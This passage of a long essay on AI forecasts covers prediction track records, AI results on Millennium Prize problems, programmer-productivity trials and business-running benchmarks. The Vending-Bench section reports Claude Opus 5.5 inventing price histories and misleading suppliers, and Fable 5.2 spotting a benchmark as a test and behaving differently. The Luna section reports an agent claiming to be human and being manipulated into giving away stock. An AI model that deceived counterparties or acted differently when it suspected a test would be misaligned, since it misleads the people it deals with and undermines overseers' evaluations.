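Marcus also publishes dated predictions around New Year. For 2025 he predicted that there would be no AGI, that few if any radiologists would lose their jobs to AI, and that driverless cars would remain limited to a modest number of cities. He also expected companies to hype agents endlessly while the agents stayed unreliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses. All of this held, although by December the exception for narrow uses had to cover programming, which is a large field. With less confidence, he predicted that the valuations of the big AI companies could start to fall in 2025, but they rose steeply. For 2026 he again ruled out AGI, correctly so far, and said people would remember 2025 as the peak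 of the bubble. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion, far more than in 2025.

Marcus's record is better than Musk's, but most of his correct predictions were that something would not change, and these earn little credit under the method that Redwood used on Amodei. If Marcus gave a 99% chance that 2025 would pass without AGI, and a typical forecaster gave 97%, he gains about 0.03 bits. He deserves more credit for his prediction about agents, because Altman, Weil and the head of Salesforce were all saying nearly the opposite. Under the same method, he loses the most for dismissing forecasts that came true, such as Eric Schmidt's about mathematics.

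The economist Bryan Caplan made a more testable sceptical prediction. In January 2023, after ChatGPT had got a D on one of his exams, he bet that no AI would earn A's on five out of six of his exams before 2029. GPT-4 earned an A on the same exam two months later. The bet covered several exams, so this did not settle it, but it suggested that he had probably misjudged the pace by years. A few other dated claims remain open. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* makes a prediction that will be easy to check, and Marcus has a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about whether AI can do eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Karpathy's remark in October 2025 that agents would take a decade also has a rough date, if he still holds to it.

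### What a motive to exaggerate proves

Many people see no need to score company leaders' predictions this way, because the leaders profit from optimism. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, warned in Fortune (2026) that executives who say how sad AI's progress makes them are also promoting their products. Redwood complains more specifically that Anthropic gains if people believe that AI is progressing fast and that the company's forecasts were right, but its plan for avoiding disasters requires the public to trust what it says about its models.

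These are good reasons to give the leaders' statements less weight, but not to believe the opposite. Suppose an executive has a 90% chance of saying AGI is near if it is near, and the same chance if it isn't. The statement is then worthless as evidence, and a listener should keep her earlier estimate. If the second figure is 60%, the statement is weak evidence that AGI is near, multiplying the odds by 1.5. It would count against AGI being near only if executives said such things more often when AGI was far away. That might be true of a company that is running out of money and needs to persuade investors, but anyone claiming this would have to show it.

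Company leaders' motives also don't all favor the same kind of forecast. While OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, Altman announced that he had overestimated job losses, at a time when it would have been convenient for people to worry less about their jobs. Anthropic called for the option of an industry-wide pause as it prepared its own share sale. Some people took this for marketing, but it could also have frightened investors away. Since incentives can explain both a boast and a retraction, they don't help much in predicting which way the next forecast will be wrong.

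Leaders with similar incentives also disagree. At Davos, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, appeared alongside Amodei and stood by his estimate of a 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He expected coding and mathematics to be easier to automate because a computer can check the results, and thought that one or two ingredients might still be missing for the hardest part of science, coming up with the right question. Google also stands to gain from hype, so the disagreement probably has more to do with the two men's beliefs about research than with their commercial interests.

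## Mathematics: from test questions to open problems

Hassabis expected mathematics to be easier to automate than most research, but hardly anyone expected AI to solve the field's most famous problems by 2026. These include the seven Millennium Prize Problems, chosen in 2000 by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians solved one in the following 25 years. Between September and November 2026, AI systems solved two more, with varying amounts of human help.

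### What people expected

In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers who had published at the top AI conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this rank was about 2054. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected it sooner. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said less than 30%, and another quarter said more than 81%. The panel's median for 2027 was 10%.

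Todd himself gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Mathematicians who used AI were also cautious. In August 2025, *The Mathematician's Assistant*, a guide to using AI in research, called the resolution of major conjectures "a distant prospect". Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted the rapid advances. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

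The AI Impacts and panel forecasts were far too slow. A stricter question on Metaculus (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, and by that definition the event has not happened yet.

### From known answers to unknown ones

The best score on FrontierMath was 2% in late 2024, about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The pace was similar in both periods when measured by the odds of a right answer, which grew 33-fold in the first year and 24-fold in the next nine months. Epoch AI's corrections to the test account for part of the later rise.

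All of these problems have known answers, so a high score doesn't prove that AI can find new mathematics. FrontierMath has a separate list of problems that nobody had solved. By autumn 2026, ten of the 49 had solutions, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The ten were six of the 22 problems ranked as moderately interesting, two of the 18 solid results, one of the six major advances and one of the three breakthroughs. *Calabi-Yau at 50* also argues that AI can now solve a well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. That rate is hard to reconcile with ten solutions out of 49, though a list of open problems leaves out everything that people found easy.

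A fairer sample might be the unpublished results mathematicians are currently working on. The First Proof benchmark collects these, along with the mathematicians' own proofs and their opinions of the difficulty. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive picture of AI's ability at research mathematics, but too new to show a trend.

### The unit distance conjecture

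In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Suppose you place many points on a flat surface and count the pairs exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the largest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model found arrangements with more pairs than that would allow.

According to Wiblin, the model listed possible ways of disproving the conjecture and went through them one at a time until only one remained, which it pursued until it succeeded. It was a general language model and used no mathematical software. People supplied the question and checked the answer, and all the ingredients of the proof were already in the mathematical literature.

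According to Wiblin, mathematicians gave three reasons why no person had found the proof. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so few were trying to refute it. The proof needed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics that specialists in the problem would rarely have met. It was also extremely laborious, and one mathematician who had started on the same approach gave up because success was far from certain.

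These reasons suggest that AI may have succeeded because it happened on a gap in human effort. One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) takes this possibility seriously. He imagines measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints are needed to reach it, and asks whether AI can find only proofs that need few. Proofs that need many hints are very hard for people too, and he sees no reason for such a limit on AI to last unless it searches possible hints much less efficiently than people do. He bets that progress is not about to stop, and says he would have recommended the disproof to the Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation.

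OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had tried, or at what cost. One success in ten attempts would be far more impressive than one in ten thousand.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Millennium problem is whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time under these equations. No real fluid could do this, so the equations would no longer describe a real one if it happened. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the equations allow it, checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every logical step.

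The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and a proof of any one settles it. OpenAI proved the two versions in which the equations break down while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the work. On 1 September the staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. About 100 agents soon solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them this result, and passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the start. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

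People therefore decided where to spend the effort and carried ideas between groups, but OpenAI does not describe them as supplying any of the mathematics during those 88 hours. Much of the mathematics already existed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a breakdown out of an infinite series of layers, each of which behaves well. The official problem requires the outside force to be smooth, but it stopped being smooth when they combined the layers. The AI systems overcame this last obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

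The rumour was also useful, because people rarely know in advance that a famous problem is within reach. It concerned Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. The two had used several companies' models to solve related problems. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had benefited from the pair's work. OpenAI denies that anyone saw the work, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the computation cost several million dollars, more than the prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim.

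Whether a fluid can break down with no outside force is a harder question. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper arguing that it can. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released by 25 November, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The version with an outside force, which is enough for the official problem, does not depend on their paper.

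### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread as evenly as they can be.

In August 2026 an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic reported that it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. According to Scientific American, Claude had tried 650 ideas that did not work, and the people supervising it did little more than encourage it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, told the magazine that there was "no pathway" from such methods to the hypothesis itself. Even a proof for 100% of the zeros would not be enough,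 because a few exceptions among infinitely many do not change the percentage.

Forecasters remained sceptical after the Navier–Stokes result. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and that Terence Tao, perhaps the most respected living mathematician, speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. This miss is harder to excuse than the earlier ones, because forecasters already knew what the systems had done in September.

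On 20 November Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. It follows an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, so the new proof replaces it with a chain of mathematical transformations. Alpöge writes that he was combining two ideas in a simplified setting, one of them already new, and that he guided the work to the right comparison with the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". Claude proposed how long the chain should be. Studying the primes up to a number X takes about √X links, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and he says that Claude did something comparable dozens of times.

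The original proof has 17 million lines of Lean, and specialists certified it the next day. Within a week, a team at Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that both versions passed every computer check. People are much further from understanding the proof. Even in a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein still takes thirteen steps of the argument on trust. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

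Alpöge's guidance may explain the difference between August and November, but Claude could also have improved in the meantime, and nobody has published a comparison. There may also be a proof that needed no AI. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had privately shared a 900-page draft months earlier, which mathematicians are still working through.

### Why mathematics moved so fast

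Proofs suit reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Numerical answers are easy to check, and Lean can check whole proofs.

Checking also helps after training. Small errors can ruin a long project, but Lean rejects a faulty step before anything else relies on it. Thousands of agents can then pursue bad ideas and waste only computing time, since one correct proof is enough. People still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the problem they meant, but for a famous problem that is much less work than reading the proof.

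The results of 2026 also usually built on a promising method that someone had already developed, but that was too laborious to finish or unknown to specialists in the problem. In October OpenAI announced that a model had settled half of another Millennium problem by putting Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, on a firm mathematical footing. The proof builds on work by Tadeusz Balaban from the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, says that ten people like Balaban could have finished the job by the 1990s. He knows of no such groundwork for the other half, the "mass gap", and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a model solves it soon, that will be better evidence of original insight than the half already done.

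### Does it carry over to other fields?

Wiblin hardly changed his timelines after the unit distance result. He already expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics, because the subject suits its training so well, and was a little surprised that it had not achieved more. He said he would change his mind if models began to have flashes of insight that changed how a whole problem is understood. Training does not directly reward such insights, and even the best mathematicians rarely have them, so they might indicate a deeper understanding that would also help in economics, chemistry or AI research.

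He said this in July, before the results on Navier–Stokes and Riemann. The √X chain is the best candidate so far for the kind of insight he described. But it came after Alpöge had steered Claude to the right setting, and we have only Alpöge's description of how it arose. Claude's record of its reasoning would be better evidence.

Others draw much stronger conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. But people chose that sign before they knew what kind of AI would produce it, and they imagined a system that was superhuman at everything. Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The best public models of November 2026 still failed ordinary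 office tasks at Epoch AI. Anthropic used an internal model for the proof, but nobody has reported that it is good at such tasks.

A more systematic way to look for wider effects is to count discoveries. METR's *Q* (2026) did this in August, before the two Millennium results, for computer security, mathematics and the improvement of algorithms:

| Field | Measure | Earlier pace | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
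| Security | Flaws disclosed in cURL, a widely used program | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security | Flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Mathematics | Solutions from Ben Green's list of 100 open problems | Just under 2 a year | 3 by August, one of them partial |
| Mathematics | New papers in combinatorics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Algorithms | Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year | No acceleration |
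| Algorithms | Best proven bound for multiplying large matrices | Tiny gains since 2010 | No acceleration |

METR concluded that discovery had accelerated sharply in security and somewhat in mathematics, but found no clear change in any of seven data series on algorithms. More papers need not mean more knowledge. In June, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that scientific papers did not contain more theorems, tables or figures than before, and that errors in mathematical theorems had not become rarer since 2022.

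Easy checking alone does not seem to explain AI's success in mathematics. A computer can also automatically measure a chess program's strength or a training run's speed, yet the figures on algorithms show no similar acceleration in these fields. METR suggests that people may have spent less on AI for these problems, that the problems may be harder for AI, or that companies may keep their discoveries secret. Another possible reason is that programmers have been improving the chess program Stockfish for years, whereas mathematics has thousands of open problems that few people have seriously attempted. That would also fit METR's speedrun experiment, in which AI made little progress on a record that many people had already improved.

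This matters for timelines because much AI research consists of making algorithms more efficient. If AI companies are secretly finding improvements as fast as OpenAI's agents find proofs, AI may already be speeding up its own development, and public data would not reveal it. If they are not, even the Riemann proof is little help in predicting when AI will start to do so.

The mathematical results refute one common reason for expecting AGI to be far away, the belief that language models can only repeat what people already know. In April 2025 Patel could still say that, as far as he knew, the models had not made a single new discovery. The results also weaken the usefulness claim, at least within mathematics. FrontierMath scores reached 40% at the end of 2025, and within five months a model had produced a result worthy of a leading journal, so the gap Todd expected between test questions and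 new ideas was short. People whose doubts are about work that no computer can check have much less reason to change their timelines.

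## Whether AI makes programmers faster: experiments and self-reports

A computer can test a program almost as easily as it can check a proof, so programming is one of the first places where AI's rising test scores should turn into useful work. It is hard to tell whether they do, because the same person can't do a job for the first time twice, once with AI and once without.

Early experiments suggested that AI makes programmers faster. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company that gave randomly selected developers an assistant that suggests the next lines of code. Across 4,867 developers, the assistant raised the number of tasks completed by 26%, with a standard error of ten percentage points. But by this measure, a developer who splits one job into three smaller ones seems three times as productive. METR avoided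 this problem in an early 2025 trial by fixing the tasks in advance, and found that AI slowed developers down.

### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) studied 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help improve. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task.

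When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They recorded their screens and reported their own working times, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, at an average of two hours each.

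| | Change in time per task with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The confidence interval for the result runs from +2% to +39%, so the trial only just rules out that AI made no difference, but it rules out a 20% time saving much more clearly. It is therefore stronger evidence that the developers were wrong about AI than that AI slowed them down. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they weren't bad at estimating time in general. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, says in Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial does not fully explain why they misjudged AI's effect.

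Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors had. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The researchers found evidence against six other explanations, including cheating, an unfamiliar editor and outdated models. The evidence on the remaining ten was unclear. For example, some developers may have accepted slower work because it took less effort, which would also help to explain why they liked the tools. All these findings are tentative because the study had only 16 developers.

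The result applies to people who knew their code extremely well and used early-2025 tools. The economist Anders Humlum told Fortune that such people may not be the right ones to push towards AI if their existing methods already work. The researchers say their result is consistent with large gains on small new projects. Most other experiments have found gains. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines 23 studies and puts the average gain in productivity at a third of a standard deviation, which would place a typical programmer with AI ahead of about 63% of those without it. The effect varied a lot between settings.

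The trial does support the usefulness claim for its period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a task from these projects, but it left out documentation or important tests. Later models had the same problem. METR's *Notes* reports a March 2026 finding that maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' solutions that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark.

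### Why METR could not simply repeat it

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR (2026) published the results in February and called them an unreliable signal, but thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier.

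Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back certain tasks in case they were assigned to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a developer has two such tasks and eight that take two hours either way. All ten take 56 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 64%. If the developer holds back the two long tasks, the trial will find no saving.

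METR thinks this affected only a minority of tasks and developers, so the real bias was presumably much smaller than in this example. But it probably made AI look less useful than it was. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and couldn't say how long the original task had taken.

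The reluctance does not prove that AI had become useful. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which must have made tedious work less attractive. People can also prefer a tool because it is pleasant, and most of the developers in the first trial kept using Cursor although it had apparently slowed them down.

METR is considering several changes to its method. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade people to accept a few days without AI. Assigning everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but would make the experiment less realistic. Allowing or forbidding AI for all of a developer's tasks, instead of deciding task by task, would also prevent this, but would make it even harder to recruit people who depend on AI. METR also plans to rely more on questionnaires and on records of people's ordinary work with agents.

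Bennett and colleagues (2026) tried to deal with the same problem in a much larger experiment, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*. They randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company to no AI, a weaker set of models or a stronger one, for one day in August. The company had removed everyone's access to AI beforehand, and employees learned their group only when they logged in, so they couldn't stay home because they had been assigned to work without AI. The tasks were new to both the employees and the models. However, the researchers left out any task that the strongest model solved at the first attempt, which removes some of the cases where AI would save the most time. They have not published results.

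### From a faster task to a faster project

Even a perfect measurement of how much AI speeds up coding would not show how much it speeds up a whole project, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding is 40% of the work and AI makes it four times as fast. Coding then takes 10% of the project's original time and everything else still takes 60%, so the project takes 70% of its original time and the programmer is about 1.43 times as fast overall. If AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take 60% of its original time. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the project takes (1 − p) + p/s of its original time.

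This assumes that the programmer does the same work as before. But people do more of a task when it takes less time. Say she still spends 40% of her day coding, so she produces four times as much code and the same amount of everything else. Without AI, that would have taken 60% + 160% = 220% of a day, and she could honestly report being 2.2 times as fast. Her work is less than 2.2 times as valuable, though, because she wouldn't have bothered to write much of that code by hand.

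METR (2026) shows that, under simple assumptions, the gain in value lies between these two figures. In one of its examples, the value of the work depends on a geometric average of the different kinds of output. The same formula with a 40% weight on coding gives 4^0.4, or about 1.74:

| What is compared | Gain |
|---|---|
| Time needed for the old mix of tasks | 1.43 times |
| Value of the work | 1.74 times |
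| Time needed for the new mix of tasks | 2.2 times |

METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy, and such tasks seem to be common. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code in January 2026, using a language model to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. By this measure, the staff were between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI. But one person judged that 3.5 of eight finished pieces of work, accounting for 47% of the estimated hours, would not have existed without AI. METR treats the speedup figures as an upper limit. Epoch AI treats its own estimates for OpenAI's agent Codex the same way, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

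The person with the highest figure ran more than 2 agents at once, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5. METR's first trial measured tasks one at a time, so it could have missed a gain from working on several in parallel.

### What reaches the user

Two large 2026 studies of software development follow the extra code through to the finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matches each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from a year earlier. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard compared more than 700 companies before and after they adopted coding agents, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). Developers submit finished changes as "pull requests", which a colleague usually reviews before they become part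 of the product.

| After adopting AI | Demirer and colleagues | Chen and Stratton |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 1.23 times |
| Finished output | 1.3 times as many releases | No significant change in completed features |

The figures for lines of code differ widely. That may be partly because Demirer and colleagues add up the effects of several kinds of tool on people who use them, while a company's average includes employees who rarely use them. But in both studies, most of the gain doesn't reach the user. Neither study assigned AI at random, so some developers may have adopted it just as they were starting a big project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

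Review seems to be the main bottleneck. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that in the Harvard data, the average time from submitting a change to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. The share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled, and companies moved more of their staff to reviewing. By March 2026, 80% of the companies had some form of AI review, but it was used on only 10.8% of pull requests.

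Part of the difficulty may be that people understand code less well when they haven't written it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small game. Roughly half used an agent that edited their code, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent finished sooner and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code. All the students then had to extend the game without the agent. Those who had used it did only slightly better, although they had started from better code. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by then, so the study is better evidence about the students' understanding than about how much time a current agent would save.

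Demirer and colleagues estimate how well extra code can substitute for human work at the later stages. Their estimate is 0.25, where 0 means extra code is useless without a matching amount of human work and 1 gives the geometric average in METR's example. At 0.25, the programmer who codes four times faster becomes about 1.5 times as valuable, slightly more than the 1.43 from the simple sum. Better models could change this by writing code that needs less review or by doing more of the reviewing.

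Companies' internal figures need the same caution. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers tens of thousands of Microsoft's engineers, who merged 24% more pull requests after adopting the new agents. Larridin, a software vendor, notes that the paper does not equate this increase with value delivered. At Anthropic, staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this makes a researcher there more than twice as productive, but he has to assume that lines of code are as valuable and as concise as they used to be. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

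### Which self-reports deserve weight

With experiments becoming so difficult, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. In one version of the value question, respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

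March 2025 was in the middle of METR's first trial, and the figure for that month is close to what the developers in the trial believed but far from what METR measured. They thought tasks took 80% of the normal time, but the tasks took 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the respondents of 2026 overestimated by as much, the doubling in value they reported would be a gain of about a third.

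Nobody knows whether the same correction still applies. People are less likely to be wrong about finishing a week's work in an afternoon than about saving ten minutes on a two-hour task, and these larger savings have become more common. But people also have more Cadillac tasks to count now. The sample is also a problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

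Sceptics can fairly conclude that programmers may feel a speed-up, and experts may expect one, when there is none. This counts against any short timeline that takes engineers' impressions as proof that AI is speeding up AI research. But the 19% slowdown is not evidence about the agents of late 2026, and people who still quote it as a fact about AI are making the same mistake as those who judged GPT-5 by its first week. The sceptics' opponents can point out that a careful experiment was out of date within a year, though the second trial did not measure a large speed-up.

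Reports of a general feeling of speed deserve less weight than reports about value, or about a specific job that someone had estimated before AI was available. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who can compare the output of many employees and may be less biased about their own work. It also wants to ask the same people the same questions again, which would help even if everyone exaggerates, because a constant exaggeration doesn't affect the trend. The rise from 1.3 to 2 is not yet such a trend, because respondents in 2026 were recalling the previous year.

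The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR considers this weak evidence too, since some people named more than their whole estimated salary. It suggests asking again with a real chance that the respondent will lose access to AI for a month.

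## Running a shop and other open-ended work

AI has done much worse at open-ended work, such as running a shop, than at programming, where tests can catch many of an agent's mistakes. A shopkeeper has no test for whether the shelves hold the right goods, and may not find out for months. AI's failures at this kind of work are the best evidence for the usefulness claim, and Wiblin says they may be the only major thing in 2026 that lowered his opinion of AI.

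### Professional tasks and whole projects

OpenAI's GDPval test uses well-defined computer tasks from 44 professions, designed by experienced professionals. Graders compare an AI's answer with a person's and choose the better one. When OpenAI published the test in September 2025, the best models won about 40% of the comparisons. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. By then the graders were AI systems instead of people, and they may rate AI answers more favorably than people do. But less than a year earlier, AI graders had still preferred the human answers, so at least some of the improvement is real.

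AI agents did far worse on longer projects. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, uses 240 real freelance projects, such as animations, architectural drawings and games. People judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent's work met that standard on 2.5% of the projects, a month after the best models had won 40% of the comparisons on GDPval. The 2.5% figure predates Claude Opus 4.5 and the better agents that followed it.

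AA-Briefcase, a test that appeared in mid-2026, gives an AI a month's work in fields such as product management and industry strategy. It has to sort through thousands of messy files and balance people's competing demands. Fable 5 led at first, but completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time. Claude Opus 5 overtook it that summer, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

An AI that scores 3% may have done much of the work well. If each task had 33 independent requirements and the AI met each one 90% of the time, it would meet all of them in only 3% of tasks. The 3% still matters to a client who needs the whole job done.

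### A simulated vending machine

Most of the tests in which AI runs a business come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023. The earliest, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), simulated a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed because it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or fell into "meltdown" loops from which it rarely recovered. These failures were no more likely once a model had filled its working memory, so a larger memory would probably not have prevented them.

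The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. The AI starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and stocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

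In mid-2025 the best models finished with about $1,000, and a year later with about $10,000. GPT-6 Astra reached $15,515 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate for a strong human strategy as roughly $63,000, about four times as much, though this figure doesn't come from people playing the game. According to Wiblin, the best strategy is also rather odd, because it involves talking suppliers into almost giving their goods away and then selling only items with very high margins, such as family-sized bags of Doritos. Nobody could run a real vending machine like that. The models' failure to look for such a strategy is more telling, because Wiblin thinks any sensible human player would try to work out how to win.

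Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports an average of $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $11,182 for the older Opus 5. Wiblin attributes some disappointing scores to training that has made models less willing to use cut-throat tactics. That explanation doesn't fit Opus 5.5 very well, since it invented price histories and misled suppliers about what they had agreed.

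Claude Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's best public model, came only 12th in November. It had identified the scenario as a test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the result. When a supplier went bankrupt, Fable 5.2 treated it as a possible trap. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its score may therefore reflect how it behaves in a suspected test more than its business sense.

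### From the office to the park

Andon Labs also installed a real vending machine, run by Claude, in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claude lost money at first, let employees talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Wall Street Journal reporters later manipulated a similar machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

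In the AI Village, a separate project, several models work alone or together on goals in the outside world, such as raising money for charity. Over more than a year they raised $2,000, sold $200 worth of merchandise, attracted 98 newsletter subscribers and organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. Wiblin finds that record unimpressive. Early models often lost track of what they were doing until a person stepped in. Later models get much further, but spend too much time planning and too little carrying out the plans. The project can't show how fast the models improved, because the goals, models and software have all changed.

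### The shop in San Francisco

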